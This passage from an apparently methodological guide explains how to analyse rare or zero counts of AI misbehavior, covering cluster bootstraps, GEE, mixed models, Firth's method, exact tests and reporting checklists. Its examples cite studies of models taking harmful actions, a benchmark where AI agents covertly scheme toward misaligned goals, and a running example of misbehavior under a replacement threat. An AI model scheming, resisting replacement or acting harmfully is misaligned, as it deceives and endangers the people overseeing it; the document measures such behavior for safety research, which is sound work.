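If a cell has no events, the cluster bootstrap gives a rate of 0% in every resample, as the ordinary bootstrap does, because none of the cell's clusters contains an event. Clustered standard errors also fail, because they come out as 0. For each pair of runs in a cluster, the formula in Bowyer and colleagues adds the product of the two runs' distances from the average. When every run scores 0, the average is 0, so all of these distances and products are 0 too.

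Combining the bootstrap with Firth's method gives an interval with some width, but it can be far too narrow. For example, if we compare 0 out of 50 with 5 out of 50 and assume for simplicity that the runs are independent, Firth's method puts the log-odds of the empty cell at −4.62 in every resample, so only the other cell varies. The bootstrap interval for the goal-conflict coefficient is about 1.1 to 3.1, while the penalized profile interval is 0.28 to 7.39.

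The bootstrap is more useful for effects that researchers can estimate from cells with events. In the running example, it could give an interval for the effect of goal conflict when the threat is present. It can also work for an average over many models when only some have zero counts. Bonás and colleagues found harmful actions in 9.9% of the cases where a model had completed the matching harmless task. Resampling whole models gave an interval from 4.6% to 16.3%, because the average changes with the number of well-behaved models in each resample. Treating the 2,733 cases as independent would give an interval from about 8.8% to 11.0%.

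Even a cell with events can cause problems if the events are concentrated in a few scenarios. If a cell's five misbehaviors all came from one of its ten scenarios, about 35% of resamples of the scenarios would omit that one and leave the cell with no events.

Researchers can also reduce each cluster to a single number. Bonás and colleagues compared each model's harmful-action rate in Hindi with its rate in English, under the ethical system prompt. The rate was higher in Hindi for 14 models and lower for 4, a significant difference ($p = 0.006$ after correction for multiple tests). The other 12 models had the same rate in both languages, mostly zero, so they provided no evidence about the direction of the effect. The six most expensive models had too many ties for a useful test.

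### Generalized estimating equations

Generalized estimating equations (GEE) fit a regression to the average rate in each condition that allows for correlation within clusters. The researcher chooses a working assumption about the correlation, for instance that every pair of runs in a scenario is equally correlated. The method uses this assumption to weight the data, then calculates standard errors from how far the clusters' results lie from the fitted rates. With enough clusters, the standard errors are valid even if the working assumption is wrong.

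GEE doesn't solve separation. If the working assumption is that runs are independent, the equations are those of ordinary logistic regression, so a separated coefficient is still infinite. *Jeffreys-Type Penalized GEE for Correlated Binary Data with an Odds-Ratio Parameterization* (Touloumis, 2026) adds a penalty like Firth's to the equations. Under the independence assumption, the result is identical to Firth's method, so the estimates are guaranteed to be finite. There is no such proof for other working assumptions.

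Touloumis tested the method on simulated data with 30, 50, 100 or 500 people, each observed four times. One predictor had three levels and separated the data. In some simulations it determined every outcome. In others it determined the outcomes only at its lowest and highest levels, and the outcomes at the middle level were random. The predictor's value either stayed the same for each person or changed between observations. Touloumis simulated 10,000 data sets for each combination.

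Ordinary GEE failed every time, meaning that it didn't converge, gave a coefficient beyond ±100 or produced unusable standard errors. The penalized version worked in at least 99.87% of data sets in every setting and almost always detected the separating predictor.

Its intervals were less reliable in small samples. The table shows how often the 95% interval for the second, non-separating predictor contained the true value when some outcomes were left to chance.

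| People | Separating predictor constant for each person | Separating predictor changes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 81.0% | 90.1% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 94.0% |

These intervals miss the true value too often, mainly because the standard errors are too small. The miss rate depends on the number of clusters, so intervals from an experiment with ten scenarios could miss more often than those in these simulations, however many runs it has. The simulations also forced some outcomes to be all 0 and others all 1, which differs from a misbehavior rate near zero throughout.

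The penalty also can't supply information that the data lack. In one of Touloumis's small examples, 20 people are observed twice and no events occur. Ordinary GEE fails, and penalized GEE with working independence gives a rate of 0.5%, 2.4% or 4.5%, depending on whether the penalty adds 0.1, 0.5 or 1 event to each condition. So Kaur's suggestion to use GEE for a clustering-adjusted bound works for a zero count only if the researcher adds a penalty, and then the penalty largely determines the answer.

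GEE software can also report a misleading correlation. It usually estimates the correlation from the differences between outcomes and fitted rates, and separation shrinks those differences toward zero. In an example without empty cells, this gave about 0.45, close to the actual 0.41. In three examples with empty cells, the estimate never exceeded 0.06 in absolute value, even when everyone's two outcomes followed the same pattern. A researcher could mistake such a small estimate for evidence that the runs are independent. Touloumis avoids the problem by adding half an observation to each cell of the table and calculating odds ratios directly from the data to measure association.

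In a real trial with 55 patients, all four women who received the active treatment were in good respiratory health at all four visits, giving 16 good outcomes and no poor ones from only four people. Ordinary GEE failed, but the penalized method gave similar estimates under three working assumptions. Touloumis tried to choose the penalty strength by predicting each patient's results from the other patients' results, but 13 strengths between 0.01 and 1 gave almost equally good predictions. Weaker penalties gave better predictions for the four women, while stronger ones were better for everyone else.

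### Mixed-effects models with all-zero groups

A mixed-effects logistic regression uses the partial pooling described earlier, but the usual software estimates the coefficients and the spread $\sigma$ by maximum likelihood, without priors. The model is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta x + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim \text{Normal}(0, \sigma).$$

Here $x$ is a factor such as goal conflict, and $u_j$ is how much scenario $j$ differs from the average. The groups can also be AI models.

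How the regression behaves depends on where the zeros are:

- **Some groups have no events.** The normal distribution keeps their baselines finite. Unlike in a regression with separate baselines, their runs still count, since they lower the estimated average and widen the spread.
- **No group has events in one condition.** The coefficient $\beta$ is still infinite. Each scenario has the same $u_j$ with and without goal conflict, so the varying baselines can't explain why every scenario was clean in one condition only. The researcher needs a penalty or a prior on $\beta$.
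- **No group has any events.** The likelihood keeps rising as $\alpha$ falls, whatever $\sigma$ is, so the data determine neither the average nor the spread. If the program reports a spread of zero, this is no evidence that the scenarios are alike.
- **Every group has only events or only non-events.** The likelihood keeps rising as $\sigma$ grows, so the estimated spread is infinite.

A regression can also let the effect of the factor vary between AI models. It will then estimate an effect even for a model with no events, but that estimate mostly reflects the average effect in the other models. Citing it as a finding about the model with no events would be a mistake.

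The intercept $\alpha$ describes a typical scenario, where the misbehavior rate can be much lower than the average across scenarios. If $\alpha = -5$ and $\sigma = 2$, the rate in a typical scenario is 0.7%, but the average is 3.2% because a few scenarios have very high rates. A safety team needs the average to predict the number of incidents, but after a zero count, that average depends heavily on an assumed $\sigma$.

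Bowyer and colleagues instead use a Bayesian beta-binomial model, with priors on both the average rate and the spread. In their simulations of clustered questions, it was the only method with correct coverage at every sample size, although they generated the data from the same priors. Those priors imply a median correlation $\rho$ of about 0.59. That is cautious for a cell of zeros, but the upper limit would depend strongly on it, so a researcher should also report the limit under a smaller $\rho$.

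## How the remedies and simpler alternatives compare

Many researchers who find an empty cell change the data or the regression until the problem goes away, instead of using the methods described so far. They may leave out the group with no events, remove a predictor, add half an event, keep sampling, or keep only the scenarios that produce misbehavior. Some of these shortcuts are harmless for a particular question, but others change the question in a way that is easy to miss.

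### Leaving out a group with no events

Bonás and colleagues analyzed the Lumen-bench results with a logistic regression that gave each AI model its own intercept. They excluded three of the 30 models because those had no harmful runs, which left 174,928 runs from 27 models. The odds of a harmful action were 11.5 times as high with the neutral system prompt as with the ethical one (95% interval 6.5 to 20.1).

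Leaving out the three models did not change this odds ratio or the other coefficients the models share, such as those for language and social pressure. A group with its own intercept and no events contributes nothing to the shared estimates, as with the two medical centers without events in the clinical trial.

Excluding the three models with no harmful actions changes the average effect in percentage points. Across all 30 models, the rate rose from 2.76% with the ethical prompt to 13.64% with the neutral one, or 10.9 points. Across the 27 models in the regression, it rose from about 3.1% to about 15.2%, or 12.1 points. The larger figure describes only models that sometimes take harmful actions, so it would be wrong to present it as the average effect over the whole benchmark.

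Even the odds ratio depends on whether runs are pooled across models or compared within each model. The pooled rates of all 30 models give an odds ratio of only 5.6. The regression compares runs of the same model, which gives an odds ratio further from 1 than pooling does when baseline rates differ greatly between models.

Leaving out a group is much worse when the group is one of the conditions under study. Without the empty baseline, the running example has only three cells. They show that goal conflict multiplies the odds by 7.7 when the threat is present, but we can't use them to estimate the effect of goal conflict on its own or the interaction.

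### Dropping the predictor

In *BIASTRACE*, Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) studied which reasoning habits precede biased answers. They gave two Qwen3 models multiple-choice questions designed to test for social stereotypes. An AI judge labeled each reasoning trace for behaviors such as overthinking or acknowledging that the reasoning might be biased. An answer counted as biased if it was wrong and matched the stereotype, which happened in 0.72% of 125,487 traces.

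In Ramineni and colleagues' regression, the label for acknowledging bias caused quasi-complete separation, and the fit did not converge properly. They compared three fits: maximum likelihood with all the labels, penalized regression with all the labels, and maximum likelihood without the label for acknowledging bias. The coefficient for overthinking was about 2.06 in all three, an odds ratio of 7.8. They reported the third fit because it converged and their penalized regression gave no valid p-values.

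The comparison is a sensible check and supports their conclusion about overthinking. But it also suggests they could have kept the label, since the other coefficients were fine with it in the regression. Firth's method would have given a finite estimate for the label too. The label was probably worth studying. Traces that combined it with overthinking and outside knowledge about demographic groups led to biased answers at up to 34 times the baseline rate with a simple prompt, but no combination that included the label stood out this way when the prompt warned about bias. A regression without the label can't test that difference.

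Dropping a predictor can also bias the coefficients that remain. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of runs with a replacement threat and never without one, and goal conflict makes no difference. Suppose also that the design is unbalanced, with most goal-conflict runs including the threat.

| | With threat | Without threat | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict | 8 / 40 | 0 / 10 | 8 / 50 |
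| No goal conflict | 2 / 10 | 0 / 40 | 2 / 50 |

The threat separates the data because none of the 50 runs without it shows misbehavior. If the researcher drops the threat from the regression, the estimated odds ratio for goal conflict is 4.6, even though goal conflict has no effect. A separating predictor is often one of the strongest in the regression, so removing it can badly bias the estimates for the other predictors.

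Dropping a variable does much less damage in a balanced experiment. In the running example, dropping the threat from the additive model lowers the odds ratio for goal conflict only from 9.3 to 8.0. Labels such as those in BiasTrace are not balanced, because the researchers observed the behaviors instead of assigning them.

### Adding one half only when there is a zero

For a two-by-two table, Firth's method adds 0.5 to each of the four counts, whether or not any of them is zero. A common variant does this only if at least one count is zero. The table below shows the average estimated log odds ratio under each rule, taken over all possible outcomes, for 50 runs per condition and a true rate of 10% with goal conflict.

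| True baseline rate | True log odds ratio | Always add one half | Add one half only with a zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.69 | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.83 |

The selective rule is less biased than the other rule at the lower baseline rate and more biased at the higher one. The better argument against it is that a single event changes the method, so odds ratios in the same paper may not be comparable. The same argument applies to using Firth's method only when the data are separated.

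The rule of adding one half also causes a problem when researchers average over many AI models. Suppose seven models each have an odds ratio of 8, and three models have no events in either condition, with the same number of runs in both. Adding one half gives those three an odds ratio of exactly 1. A simple average of the ten log odds ratios then corresponds to an odds ratio of 4.3, so the three models lower the average even though their data contain no information about the odds ratio. Weighting each model by its precision reduces this distortion but doesn't remove it.

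### Running until something happens

In *Bring More Data!—A Good Advice?*, Šinkovec, Geroldinger and Heinze (2019) used simulations to test the seemingly obvious remedy for an empty cell, which is to collect more data. They compared applying Firth's method to the original data with adding observations until the separation disappeared and then using maximum likelihood.

They simulated 1,000 data sets for each of 72 settings, which combined 80, 200 or 500 observations, two, five or ten predictors, event rates of 10% or 25%, and four sizes of effect. To compare the strategies fairly, they multiplied the mean squared error (the average squared difference between the estimate and the true coefficient) by the number of observations used. By this measure, Firth's method was more efficient in all but four settings, where the strategies were almost equal. Continued sampling required, on average, up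 to 11.8 times the original number of observations.

| Average over the simulated settings | Firth, original data | Maximum likelihood after more sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, 25% event rate | 95.5% | 96% |
| Coverage, 10% event rate | 96% | 96% |
| Power, 25% event rate | 49.7% | 49.8% |
| Power, 10% event rate | 25.9% | 33.7% |

Firth's method therefore makes better use of each observation, but it can't make up for a lack of data. With 80 observations and a 10% event rate, its power stayed near 5% however strong the effect was. It also underestimated strong effects in small samples. In further simulations, a log-F prior behaved much like Firth's method and sometimes had smaller errors.

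Stopping data collection as soon as separation ends also affects the estimate, because the last observation always contradicts the earlier pattern. Šinkovec and colleagues describe a colonoscopy study in which the procedure succeeded in all 239 patients who took one type of laxative. After more patients were added, the final data contained one failure among 267 patients who took this laxative, and its Firth coefficient fell from 1.95 to 1.01. In the added patients alone, the coefficient was −0.84.

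The bias can be much larger when the true rate is near zero, as it often is in misbehavior experiments. If the true rate in a cell is 1%, and a researcher does 50 runs and continues until the first misbehavior only if all 50 are clean, the observed rate will average about 1.6%. If the researcher instead stops at the first misbehavior, with no minimum number of runs, it will average 4.7%, because an event in one of the first few runs produces a very high rate. Under either rule, the experiment never ends if misbehavior is impossible in that cell.

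Researchers can still run larger experiments, as long as they set the number of runs or a stopping rule in advance and use an analysis that matches it.

### Keeping only scenarios that produce misbehavior

Researchers can also avoid zeros by selecting scenarios in which a model has already misbehaved. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 400 scenarios for studying scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals. Each scenario gives an AI agent a harmless task, some files and a set of tools. To select the scenarios, the researchers ran four AI models as the agent, each with a conflicting long-term goal and a light hint to pursue it. They kept a scenario only if an AI judge found scheming by at least one of the four.

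Ruan and colleagues then tested five models. With no long-term goal, pressure or hint, the models schemed in 22% to 32% of runs. Adding a long-term goal raised the rate to 74%–81% in four of the models. They warn that these figures do not estimate how often scheming happens in real use.

Suppose half of the candidate scenarios never produce scheming and the other half produce it in 40% of runs. The average rate across all candidates is 20%, but only scenarios of the second kind can pass the filter, so the benchmark's average is 40%. To recover the original 20%, a reader would need to know how many candidates the researchers discarded and why.

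Researchers should also rerun the selected scenarios and exclude the runs used to select them. If every scenario had the same 5% rate of scheming, about 19% would show it at least once in four runs and pass the filter. Scheming would appear in 27% of the filtering runs for those scenarios, but in only 5% of fresh runs.

The filter can also exaggerate differences between conditions. SchemeArena's filtering runs included a long-term goal, so scenarios in which a goal had little effect were more likely to be filtered out. The increase from 22–32% to 74–81% is therefore probably larger than it would be across all the candidate scenarios. If the reported rates come from new runs made after filtering, selection can't explain the whole increase, because it can't create an effect that no scenario has.

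Comparisons between AI models need similar care because three of the five tested models (Qwen3-32B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini) also took part in the filtering, which favors scenarios that suit them. This is unlikely to be the main reason for the differences, since Qwen3-8B took no part in the filtering and still had the highest rate with a goal alone, 81%.

The judge is a bigger concern. When Ruan and colleagues compared it with human labels, its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that really were scheming) were both 83.03%, and it missed no scheming. These figures are possible only if the judge flagged every run in the comparison. About one flag in six was wrong, and the comparison gives no evidence that the judge can recognize a harmless run. False alarms may have let some scenarios through the filter, and may explain part of the 22–32% rate without a goal.

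### Firth's method and exact methods compared

In SAS's simulations, described earlier, Firth's method and the exact method both detected a very large true effect in all 1,000 tables. The lowest lower limit for the odds ratio was 10.4 with Firth's method and 11.2 with the exact method. In 1,000 sets of 20 matched pairs, the two methods gave similar estimates on average, but Firth's were less extreme, with a highest odds ratio of 71 compared with 195 for the exact method. SAS says its comparison is not exhaustive and refers readers to a 2006 paper by Georg Heinze for more detail on separated data.

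*Assessing Covariate-Adjusted Risk Differences in Small-Sample Clinical Trials* (Schnuerch, Ocampo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten methods on simulated trials with 30 to 150 patients, running 50,000 trials for each of 45 settings. The treatment raised the response rate from 20% by 0, 15 or 30 percentage points, and two other yes-or-no patient features could also affect the response. When those features had strong effects, over 30% of the data sets from the smallest trials were separated.

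| Method | False positives | Power | Estimated difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact unconditional test | always below 5% | lowest | unbiased |
| Firth with the FLIC correction | well below 5% with 30 patients | low in small trials | too small, but with less random error |
| Ordinary logistic regression with the usual standard errors | well above 5% with 30 patients | highest | unbiased |

The regression methods in this table predict the difference in response rates, so separation by a patient feature had little effect on them. Separation by the treatment was more serious and often led to false positives. Schnuerch and colleagues point out that removing the other features doesn't fix this. Their intervals based on Firth's method had coverage very close to 95% when the treatment worked.

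A response rate of 20% is well above 0%, and Schnuerch and colleagues leave rates close to 0% for future work. However, power is easy to calculate directly when the baseline has no events. Suppose the true baseline rate is so low that 50 runs almost always produce no events, and the true rate with goal conflict is 10%. A test's power is then the probability that the goal-conflict condition produces enough events for significance at the 5% level.

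| Two-sided test | Misbehaviors needed in 50 runs | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio | 3 | 89% |
| Firth, penalized likelihood ratio | 4 | 75% |
| Score | 4 | 75% |
| Boschloo | 5 | 57% |
| Fisher | 6 | 38% |
| Firth, Wald | 8 | 12% |

The likelihood-ratio test has the highest power only because it rejects the null hypothesis too easily, as shown earlier. Of the tests in the table, only Boschloo's and Fisher's guarantee at most 5% false positives at every true rate, and Boschloo's is much more powerful. With Firth's method, switching from the penalized likelihood-ratio test to the Wald test reduces the power from 75% to 12%.

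### Average differences from penalized regressions

A regression gives odds ratios, but a safety team may want an average difference in percentage points. Researchers can calculate one by standardization, also called g-computation. They use the fitted regression to predict the probability of misbehavior for every run, once with the factor on and once with it off, and then average the differences.

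In ordinary logistic regression, the average predicted rate matches the observed rate both among runs with the factor and among runs without it. *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials with many covariates* (Alene, Van Lancker and Vansteelandt, 2026) explains that Firth's penalty and Bayesian priors break this equality. The average difference in predicted rates can then be wrong.

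In the running example, the observed effect of goal conflict averages 21 points over the two levels of the threat. The fitted rates from Firth's method give 20.6 points. FLIC gives 19.8, which is further off because FLIC changes only the intercept. This makes the overall average of the fitted rates equal the observed average, but it doesn't match the observed rates with and without goal conflict separately.

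Alene and colleagues correct this with a second logistic regression, fitted by ordinary maximum likelihood. It starts from the log-odds that the penalized regression predicted for each run and adds only an intercept and a coefficient for the factor. This moves the predictions just enough to match both observed rates, and the difference in the running example returns to 21 points.

The correction does not help if no run without the factor shows misbehavior. The second regression is then separated too, and its predictions for all those runs go to zero. The result is the observed difference between the two rates, for which Newcombe's interval is better than a standard error.

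Correcting the estimate doesn't make its interval reliable. Alene and colleagues simulated trials with many predictors and applied the correction throughout. The table shows how often 95% intervals contained the true difference in one setting with 100 patients.

| Predictors | Firth | Cauchy prior |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.0% | 92.3% |
| 10 | 91.1% | 92.1% |
| 40 | 63.9% | 67.3% |

The estimates had little bias, but the standard errors were too small because each regression was predicting the same outcomes it had been fitted to. Cross-fitting largely solves this by predicting each fifth of the data from a regression fitted to the other four fifths. With 40 predictors, it raised coverage to 92.2%. The problem is much smaller in a crossed experiment with two or three factors than in one that also adjusts for dozens of features of each transcript.

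### The running example under each method

The table shows the results for the running example. Effects are in log-odds except in the last row, and ranges in parentheses are 95% intervals. The exact estimates are median-unbiased. In the Bayesian analyses, cells with events have their rates fixed at the observed values.

| Method | Goal conflict without the threat | p-value | Interaction | p-value |
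|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, Wald | +∞, no usable interval | near 1 | −∞, no usable interval | near 1 |
| Maximum likelihood, likelihood ratio | +∞ (0.83 to ∞) | 0.007 | −∞ (−∞ to 1.48) | 0.27 |
| Firth, penalized likelihood ratio | 2.50 (0.28 to 7.39) | 0.02 | −0.56 (−5.5 to 2.0) | 0.71 |
| Exact conditional | 1.98 (−0.05 to ∞) | 0.056 | 0.21 (−∞ to 2.53) | 1 |
| Normal prior, scale 2.5 | 3.0 (0.9 to 6.4) | none | 88% probability of being negative | none |
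| Percentage points, from Wilson limits | 10 (0.9 to 21.4) | none | 22 (2.0 to 39.2) | none |

All the methods except the Wald test give fairly similar evidence that goal conflict increases misbehavior, though the exact conditional result is just short of significance at the 5% level. They differ on how large the effect could be. For the interaction in log-odds, however, every interval includes both positive and negative values.

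### Choosing a method

The exact one-sided bound is enough to show how high a single rate could be, without a regression. The main decision is what to count as an independent unit. When all the runs come from a few scenarios, a bound that counts scenarios rather than runs is safer for claims about new scenarios.

An unconditional test such as Boschloo's suits a comparison of two cells, as long as the researcher chooses it in advance. The p-value should come with an interval for the effect's size, either Newcombe's in percentage points or Firth's profile interval in log-odds. If the analysis has to adjust for other factors, Firth's method with penalized likelihood-ratio tests is a good default. A Bayesian regression is preferable if the researchers have information about plausible effects. It is also preferable if the data set is large and both the factor and the misbehavior are rare, because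 Firth's estimate can then have the wrong sign.

Researchers studying an interaction first need to choose a scale, and percentage points suit questions about the number of incidents. If they need log-odds and a cell is empty, reporting the whole interval, including an infinite end, is more informative than reporting a finite estimate from a penalty or prior.

In experiments with many AI models, a regression with an intercept for each model works well for estimating an effect that the models share. But to estimate an average over all the models, the researcher has to keep those with no events, either by averaging differences in rates or by using a hierarchical model. In both cases, the results should include a separate upper bound for each AI model with no events.

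### What to report

Readers can check most of these choices if a paper includes the following:

- the number of runs and misbehaviors in every cell, including groups that the regression leaves out and scenarios that the researchers discarded
- the result of a check for separation, with the coefficients it affects
- the method, and whether the researchers chose it before they saw the counts
- the penalty or prior, including its scale and the coding of each factor
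- the type of interval and test, whether it is one-sided or two-sided, and which unit it treats as independent
- how the main results change with one more event in each empty cell, and with a second reasonable prior or method
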